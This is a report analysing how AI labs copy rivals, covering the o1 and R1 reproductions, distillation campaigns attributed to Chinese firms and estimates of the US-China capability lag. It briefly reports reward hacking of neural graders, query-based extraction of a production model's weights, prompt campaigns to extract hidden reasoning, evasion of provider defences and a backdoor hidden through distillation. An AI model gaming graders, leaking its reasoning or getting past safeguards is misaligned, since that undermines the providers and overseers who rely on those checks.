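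Baker's group could do this in seven months partly because it was already so strong, having come second in the 2020 contest. Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers* describes Baek and her colleagues as having "only a rough idea of the model's architecture", but a rough idea is much more useful to a runner-up than to a newcomer.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) revealed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to improve its own reasoning traces. Two charts showed that o1's score in the AIME mathematics competition rose steadily with more training and with more thinking time per question. The charts were perhaps the most useful part for a rival deciding whether to spend money on the same approach.

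OpenAI published a few complete traces as examples and hid the rest from customers, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. The announcement left out the learning algorithm, the practice problems, the grading method and the model's size.

DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* counts 11 tests on which DeepSeek published scores for both R1 and o1, and o1 scored higher on six. Since companies tend to publish the tests their models do well on, o1 was probably somewhat better overall.

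However, DeepSeek had done most of the work before or alongside o1. It had already published its reinforcement-learning algorithm and a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running. Its base model, V3, came out in December 2024 after a training run of about 55 days on 2,048 chips. Epoch AI judges that building a base model that good and that cheap to run was most of the difficulty. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning since 2023, so the 130 days are counted from its announcement, not its discovery. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning training working about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, a laboratory with a strong base model and plenty of compute needed little more than the announcement to do the same.

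Training R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, including 3 × 10²⁴ for pre-training. The estimate for o1 is ten times higher, but Epoch AI calls it speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o1's reasoning training took.

Even for R1, early estimates of the reasoning stage's cost were far too high. Soon after the release, Epoch AI estimated $1 million in chip time, assuming that the model generated about 65,000 answers at each training step, a figure from DeepSeek's earlier work. The fuller version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives 512, and the cost turned out to be nearer $300,000. The correction barely changes R1's total cost, most of which is pre-training, but it makes the reasoning stage look even cheaper for anyone who already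 has a base model.

Some later reproductions used even less compute. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, released the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning lasted 90 steps, with eight attempts at each of 64 problems per step. That is about 46,000 attempts, compared with more than five million for R1-Zero. This stage used less than 0.01% of the compute of pre-training. But Microsoft had first trained the model on examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so Phi-4-reasoning reproduced high scores and the last stage of the recipe, but not the base model or the discovery of reasoning by trial and error.

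### What a follower still has to pay for

A follower that knows the right method still has to find a version of it that works. DeepSeek's early attempts with small models failed, and a lab that stopped there might have concluded that the idea was wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a setting that limits how much each update can change the model. Setting it too low discarded much of what the model could have learned, while setting it too high could make training unstable. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to grade answers to reasoning problems, because models learn to exploit the grader's mistakes in long training runs. OpenAI's announcement included none of these details.

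Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments like these than on final training runs, and argues that borrowed ideas therefore haven't made experiments unnecessary. The argument is sound, but some of that compute must go to developing the companies' own ideas rather than rediscovering other people's.

A lab can copy a rival's design more easily than its engineering skill. Zhang and colleagues copied most of GPT-3's settings but still struggled during two months of training. They trained on 992 chips, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. At times the model's errors suddenly grew, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved version and continue with smaller updates. They also tried a different training algorithm but switched back when progress stalled.

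In training V3, DeepSeek also had to move large amounts of data between chips. The network contains many specialised parts, called experts, spread over many chips. Each token passes through only a few experts, but this still requires traffic between chips at nearly every layer. Epoch AI calculates that without optimisation, this traffic alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of the actual run. DeepSeek placed experts that often work together close to each other, and moved data while the chips were calculating. Even so, it used only about 23% of the chips' theoretical speed.

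Money can make up for inexperience to some extent. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2022 a team with $2 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 only if it had the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because the budget would have covered their failed runs and wasted chip time.

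The time needed is harder to reduce. Epoch AI notes that a follower who fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train an equivalent, while the leader kept advancing. Research comes before that training, so Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* compares each period's research spending with the final training runs of models released a quarter later.

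Epoch AI also doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI concedes that market value is not directly comparable with compute, so this result is only a hint about the size of the effect.

### Borrowing in the other direction

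A borrowed method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a discovery makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a company with ten times its rival's compute keeps that advantage. Epoch AI therefore stresses that leading labs copy methods too.

One example is GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek published in 2024 and used to train R1. The usual method needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO instead compares attempts with one another, which saves memory and compute. Microsoft later used GRPO to train Phi-4-reasoning, and Nvidia used it to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia also trained its model on text generated by R1.

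The leaders get better information from this exchange, since DeepSeek published a detailed paper and the weights, whereas OpenAI published a blog post with charts. But a follower can learn from everything the leader did first, while the leader can learn only from what the follower has added. Epoch AI's view that borrowing does not favour the follower by much is plausible, but showing that both sides borrow isn't enough to establish it.

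### Theft and inference

Theft could supply what announcements leave out. For instance, the chip secrets that Linwei Ding took from Google concern the engineering of large computing systems. Meta's team had to acquire that sort of knowledge through two months of breakdowns. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified about 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and concluded that defending against the most capable states would take far more investment than developers were making.

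Customers can also infer a little about a hidden model from its responses. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. They also worked out the width of a newer model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. Knowing the width can help a rival estimate the size of the whole network, but the final layer is only a small part of that network, and the researchers did not recover the layers beneath it.

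## What is known about Chinese labs copying American models?

Most of the public evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers comes from the companies that sell access to those models. These companies can see what a customer asked, when, from which network address and with which payment card, but not what the customer did with the answers. That limit causes most of the disagreement about the evidence.

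### What the companies detected

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft said the model had learned partly from ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Later that year, a US House committee concluded that DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have used unlawful distillation, according to Mahmood's congressional testimony (2026).

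Anthropic published detailed figures on 23 February 2026, a year after R1. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the accounts broke its access rules as well as its ban on training competing models.

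In June Anthropic wrote to two senators, accusing Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses. The letter cited more than 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. On 10 September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gives counts for five of them, which total about 190 million exchanges.

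| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | Collected reasoning traces to train Qwen; used Claude in its own AI research |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Collected coding, tool use and reasoning; answered some of its own customers with Claude |
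| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Collected reasoning; answered some of its own customers with Claude |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Collected reasoning traces and had Claude clean them |
| Xiaomi, a phone maker | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Put its own users' conversations to Claude to make training data |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Collected coding and tool use; later ran a reselling service |
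| SenseTime, an AI company | None | No count | Bought other people's conversations with Claude |

The September counts cover different periods, so the totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times Moonshot's 250,000, although its total was smaller. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million a day. Alibaba's June and September figures can't be added together because both include May and the first days of June.

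Two other American companies reported similar activity on 12 February 2026. In a memo to the House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American work. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI had linked the accounts to DeepSeek employees. FDD adds that they allegedly went through third-party routing services and unauthorised resellers. OpenAI had also detected new methods designed to evade its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026).

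Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected its reasoning traces. Toner told the Senate that all three companies had caught Chinese firms, but Google names no company or country in its account of these attempts, which it attributes to private companies and researchers all over the world.

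### Tracing accounts to a company

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, the data attached to each request, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. The data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

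MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company gathering training data would do that, but so would any software company that wanted the best available assistant. The timing is therefore useful mainly because it agrees with the other indicators.

Resellers make it harder to tell which company is behind a request. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In the September report, Anthropic says some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A count for one company could therefore include another's requests. It could also be too low. A developer may buy conversations that ordinary users had with Claude through a reseller, as SenseTime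 allegedly did, and the provider would see only the ordinary users.

The case against MiniMax may be the weakest of the September cases. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not to any Chinese ones, and infers that the purpose was to collect the conversations. That suspicion is reasonable, but a company could also make money just by reselling American models to people who can't buy them directly.

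The request logs are private, so outsiders must take all these attributions largely on trust. Anthropic also stands to gain from them, because it competes with these companies and used its February announcement to argue for restricting China's access to chips. The basic charge still seems credible, because OpenAI separately made a similar one and the details are specific enough to be embarrassing if false. Toner, who is sceptical about how much distillation explains, also says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies do it.

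### From an exchange to a trained model

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to set out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, and to grade answers against a marking scheme, which would supply scores for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, that would get past a censor. Anthropic thinks this was to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects. Few ordinary customers would want any of this in bulk, which suggests that the requests were meant to collect training data.

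It is much harder to tell how many of the exchanges became training data. The September report shows that some had other uses. Over one ten-day period, Anthropic says, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. It also kept at least some such exchanges for training. Z.ai sent over 3 million requests in ten days, mostly to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba's staff used Claude for ordinary programming help in building their research systems.

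The totals seem to reveal little about what the labs did. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Epoch AI assumed MiniMax's were, they would contain roughly 1.5 trillion tokens, about 75 times what Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3. Alibaba may have thrown most of that away, used it in an earlier stage of training, or sent much shorter requests.

The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distill R1 into smaller models. On that evidence alone, Claude's answers could have been only a modest part of DeepSeek's training data. The July figure is about 80 times larger, but it includes requests from DeepSeek's customers.

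In September, Anthropic made the stronger claim that Alibaba had turned Claude's reasoning traces into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The report does not explain how Anthropic knows this. Anthropic may have seen the work directly, because some of these companies used Claude to write their software. SenseTime, for example, allegedly had Claude build its distillation system and then launch and monitor the training runs.

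But the 151 million exchanges can't have helped train all three versions. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) mentions that Qwen 3.6 Plus was already popular with developers in early April, before the period that Anthropic counted. If that model or its predecessor was trained on Claude's traces, those traces must have come from earlier exchanges. The total is therefore relevant mainly to Qwen 3.7 and any later models.

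Even a complete list of the training data would not show how much Claude's answers improved a model. Only the developer could find that out, by training the model with and without them. Toner thinks public information is not enough to determine how much distillation contributes, but that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

### The government's list of source models

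The American government's accusations also became more specific during 2026. In April, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. On 8 September, the NSA (which collects foreign signals intelligence), CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a Shanghai developer that Anthropic had not accused. They judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

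The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because the number of requests does not show how much a developer relied on distillation.

The most useful part of this advisory is a list of the American models that each company allegedly used. DeepSeek supposedly distilled twelve of them between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. This can't be right as written, because V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, when most of the twelve did not yet exist. In the table, the gap between an American model's release and the first DeepSeek model that could have learned from it is about a month.

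| American model on the list | Released | Earliest DeepSeek model it could have served |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | The V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
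| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | Late V3.1 and experimental V3.2, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | The final V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match the name of any OpenAI product. The first could be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and the second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. So at most three of the twelve were available in time for the original R1.

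A charitable reading is that the agencies meant the whole V3 and R1 families, including later updates. The list then makes sense, apart from the claim that the distillation ended in mid-2025. The Gemini entry also has some outside support. FDD notes that developers suspected DeepSeek of using Gemini soon after the R1 update appeared, and the Gemini previews came out at about the right time.

The list is weak evidence about the original R1, though. The few listed models that were available in time to train it were ordinary chat models, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is not on the list. DeepSeek could still have asked GPT-4o to work through problems step by step, but no model on the list could have given the first R1 the long reasoning traces that made it famous.

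The agencies also say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so only later versions of M2 could have benefited. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. It also names one Google image model twice, by its official name and by its nickname, Nano Banana. The list seems more like an inventory of every American model the company used than a record of what went into Kimi.

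The advisory's most consequential claim is that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to train Kimi K3. The dates allow for this, because Fable 5 was available by early June 2026 and Kimi K3 followed in July. But as published, the claim conflicts with Anthropic's account from two days later. Anthropic reported that only one of its misuse cases had involved a Fable or Mythos model, and the attempt on Fable that it described was by Z.ai, which gave up. Moonshot may have obtained Fable's answers from a reseller, or the agencies may have had other information.

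### What Chinese researchers have published

Some of the best evidence comes from papers in which Chinese researchers describe their own copying. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in November 2026. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

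Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored the material before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, a team from a university and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans that taught a smaller model how to coordinate several AI agents.

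Attribution is clear in this case because the researchers name the models and say what they did with the answers. Ten thousand examples can improve a skill, but they are too few to show much about how a flagship model is trained. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

According to The Straits Times, Chinese policy papers encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, especially in factories, but do not tell companies to copy American models. One person familiar with the discussions said that developers had recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output. The question suggests the developers saw a legal or political risk in something they were doing or considering.

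Chinese military researchers also publish on copying American models. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of their papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, including those Cheung reviewed. In one case, researchers in a People's Liberation Army unit used GPT-3.5 to summarize software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so they could process sensitive code without sending it to an outside service. They found no significant difference in quality. Reuters describes the unit as a Beijing intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force.

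Researchers at the North University of China, which has links to the weapons industry, used a small Claude model to generate data for a program that classifies social media posts. Another team, working with a police counterterrorism laboratory, collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. The tasks are narrow and most of the models are old. Cheung points out that Chinese journals publish one or two years after the work is done, so the papers show the minimum that such institutions can do now.

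Cheung has weaker evidence for his further claim that Chinese researchers are learning to hide distillation. One paper he cites is about federated learning, in which many machines train one model together. It uses distillation to disguise a hidden flaw that one participant plants in the shared model, not to hide the use of a rival model's answers. Three of his endnotes also appear to be attached to the wrong papers. His examples of American models being used in military research are more convincing, particularly where Reuters checked the same papers.

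### Do the models resemble each other?

An outsider might be able to detect distillation without seeing any logs if the student model takes on traits of its teacher. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested for this by prompting models to depart from their usual self-descriptions. Cheung reports that answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These two models and Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus were at or near the top of the team's ranking of how strongly each model's answers suggested distillation.

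The result is some evidence of copying, but it could also have an innocent explanation. The web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, and a model trained on enough of it may learn that AI assistants usually introduce themselves by those names. The test can't distinguish a company that bought a million answers from one that didn't clean its web data carefully.

Watermarks could be stronger evidence of copying. A provider can bias its model's choice of words in a pattern that readers don't notice but a program can detect. Experiments have shown that a model trained on the text can pick up the pattern. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in July 2026 that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. That would be good evidence if outsiders could repeat the test, although a model could also pick up a watermark from AI-written text on web pages.

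None of these resemblances suggests that anyone took the weights. NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), a paper from the University of Virginia, concludes that outsiders cannot determine whether DeepSeek had stolen weights, but that the lack of secondary signs makes it unlikely.

### The Chinese replies

Chinese officials have mostly answered in general terms. The embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer (*White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*). Military Times reports that by July Beijing was accusing Washington of AI "hegemonism" and arguing that American companies did similar things.

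China's position seems to have been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting when it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no firm commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

In July, Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. Anthropic says that Moonshot collected Claude's reasoning to train its models, but does not name K3. The denial and the accusation may be about different things, since a developer can use a rival's answers in post-training and still have invented the architecture and paid for the pre-training. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not comment when Anthropic published its report, according to Exame (2026).

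Fudan University's May analysis offers a fuller defence. It does not dispute that the exchanges took place, but argues that everyone in the field trains on stronger models' outputs and that Americans call it theft only when Chinese companies do it. It cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early chatbots that American academics made with text from OpenAI's models. It also points out that distillation could not have supplied DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts efficiently, which are original and widely admired.

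The best-known example of an American company building on a Chinese model is Cursor, which makes a programming tool. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers noticed the name in the software's responses, and a Cursor co-founder admitted it. Cursor later said that only about a quarter of the compute had gone into the Chinese base model. The case is a poor parallel to the copying Anthropic alleges, because Moonshot had published its weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic had forbidden the use of Claude that it complains about. Anthropic also says the accounts involved relied on false identities and stolen cards.

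Books are a closer comparison. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors that it had downloaded about 7 million pirated books to train its models. Earlier that year, a judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims about acquiring and keeping pirated copies go ahead. The same distinction is useful in the dispute over copying models. American companies can object to how their rivals got hold of their work more easily than they can argue that learning from other people's work is wrong in itself, which is a hard position for them to maintain.

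## How much does copying shorten the gap?

Published estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from about three months to about ten, partly because people disagree and partly because they measure different things. The effect of copying is harder to measure, because it is the difference between the actual lag and what the lag would have been without copying.

### Ways of measuring the lag

The usual method measures how long ago the leader first had the capabilities the follower has now. Anyone planning ahead may care more about when the follower will reach today's frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, defines the gap in roughly this second way, as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another.

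The two methods agree only if both sides improve at the same speed. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete in half of attempts. Mozilla found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the open models were 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling behind. But the open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months. At that speed, they would reach the September frontier in 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1 months. Both doubling times are fitted trends that may not last, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

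The starting date can matter even more. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3. The first American model to beat that appears to have been OpenAI's o3, with 146.8. The lag was seven months if counted from o3's announcement on 20 December 2024, but a little over three if counted from its release on 16 April 2025. It looks longer if measured by the time Chinese models took to match o3. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in September, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December all scored slightly lower than o3, the last of them more than seven months after o3's release.

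Those differences are small compared with the margins of error. Qwen3's true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 141.9 to 148.4, and at the top of that range it would have beaten both o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which was two weeks old. The average lag is therefore more useful than any single comparison. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14.

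ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, suggests that the real lag is about two months longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The two-month figure is one writer's guess, but the real lag probably is longer.

The measured gap also depends on the tests used. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a comparable Western model was only about four months old. It also cites an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. An American government study in May found a similar gap. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese labs are tailoring their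 models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to. If so, the private tests give the better estimate, although fewer people can check them.

In cybersecurity, the estimated gap can depend heavily on the test used. CyberGym tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Z.ai reported CyberGym scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*. But when Epoch AI looked at cybersecurity more broadly in October, it put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the American frontier.

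British estimates differ too. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites a government assessment that the leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The most recent calculation gives about three months. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka made it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs models through dozens of tests.

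| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models on many tests | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Tveit Ihle | Before June 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Tveit Ihle | Before June 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| British government | 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | Chinese models and the American frontier | 4 to 7 |
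| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | About 3 |

A three-month lag is consistent with a large gap in scores. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, has 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The lag is measured from the date on which the leader first matched the follower's current model. When the leader releases a much better model, the gap in points widens at once, but that date doesn't change. The lag grows only afterwards, if the follower fails to respond.

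Six or seven months is a fair central figure for the lag in 2026, based on these estimates, though the lag is shorter on popular public tests and longer on private ones. All the estimates measure the lag while Chinese developers were copying.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress has made the most explicit attempt to isolate the effect of distillation. As ChinaTalk describes the analysis, the leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Using the limited experimental evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models, the institute estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, or half.

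A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings. If four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25 months. The 6.5 months attributed to distillation therefore equal two doublings, or multiplying Chinese compute by four. 80,000 Hours likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. On this estimate, Chinese labs have a sixteenth of the leaders' compute but perform as though they had a quarter.

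The remaining 6.5 months closely match the measured lag, which supports the estimate, but the match may be too close. If distillation accounts for the whole difference between 13 months and 6.5, then published papers, hiring, stolen secrets and methods rebuilt from public clues save no time. ChinaTalk thinks these other kinds of borrowing also help, and gives the example of two identical labs, one of which waits a few months and buys the same training tasks for a tenth of the price. It therefore suspects that fast following as a whole saves more than 6.5 months, and concludes that China would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. But that total leaves out the two months ChinaTalk added earlier for unreleased models, which would bring it to more than 15.

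### How firm are the 13 months?

A simple model shows what the 13 months depend on. Suppose both sides have equally good methods and the leader always has R times as much compute. Suppose also that effective compute, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows G-fold each year. The follower then has to wait until growth has made up the factor R:

lag in months = 12 × log₂R / log₂G

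With R at 16, a lag of 13 months requires G to be about 13. In this model, faster progress shortens the lag even when the leader's compute advantage stays at 16-fold, because a 16-fold improvement takes less time.

A policy report by IFP supports two different figures for how many months of lead a doubling of compute is worth. It puts the American compute advantage at about ten to one and the lead at about eight months, and cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add roughly seven more. A tenfold advantage would then be worth 15 months, or about 4.5 months per doubling. But the same report says that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If compute also nearly triples each year, effective compute grows about 28-fold annually and a doubling is worth only 2.5 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, equates five times the compute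 with three to six months, or 1.3 to 2.6 months per doubling.

The next table gives the lead that compute alone would produce under each of these values. Seven-to-one is Epoch AI's estimate of the ratio between the two countries' total compute.

| American compute advantage | 2.5 months per doubling | 3.25 months per doubling | 4.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 7.0 months | 9.1 months | 12.6 months |
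| 10 to 1 | 8.3 months | 10.8 months | 14.9 months |
| 16 to 1 | 10.0 months | 13.0 months | 18.0 months |

Subtracting a measured lag of 6.5 months leaves 0.5 to 11.5 months for copying to explain. Some cells are more likely than others. The 16-to-one ratio is more relevant to who builds the best model because it compares labs rather than whole countries. Even in that row, copying would explain 3.5 to 11.5 months.

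The model also assumes that Chinese labs have equally good methods. That assumption matters more if algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high.

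Kaplan's statement could raise or lower the estimate. If new methods spread quickly, rapid algorithmic progress shortens the lead that a given stock of chips provides, and distillation explains less of why the gap is small. If the leaders can keep their methods secret, most of the delay before followers learn them adds to the lag, and the lead without copying could be longer than 13 months. Distillation might then help followers by more than the compute it saves, because a follower who trains on a model's answers gets some of the benefit of the secret methods without learning them.

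Algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. An American lab with 16 times the chips can run far more experiments, so part of its algorithmic lead comes from its chips. A formula that treats compute and algorithms as independent leaves out this effect.

### Can distillation be worth four times the compute?

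The second part of the institute's estimate, the 6.5 months from distillation, needs to be tested separately. For distillation to be worth four times the compute, it has to replace three-quarters of the compute a lab would otherwise need. If it replaces only half, it is worth twice the compute, or 3.25 months.

American firms now devote more than half of their compute to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Copying can't save most of that compute, because it goes to the model's own attempts, which a rival's answers can't replace. So a fourfold gain looks high if distillation only saves a lab from repeating work.

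However, good examples may do more than save work. In DeepSeek's experiment, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone performed much worse than its distilled counterpart. Counting only the work that copying replaces would miss a benefit like that.

Much of the argument relies on this experiment, which used small students and full reasoning traces. But a Chinese lab copying Claude is usually training a much larger model, from partly hidden reasoning, and wants it to be good at nearly everything. IFP notes that a student can benefit less the smaller it is compared with its teacher, so a compute shortage also limits what Chinese labs get from distillation.

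Anson Ho of Epoch AI based his April 2026 guess of a several-fold saving on the R1 results and two other examples. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how its developers made it, so Ho treats a sixfold saving as an upper bound. He also notes that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Ho admits that neither example measures savings in compute directly.

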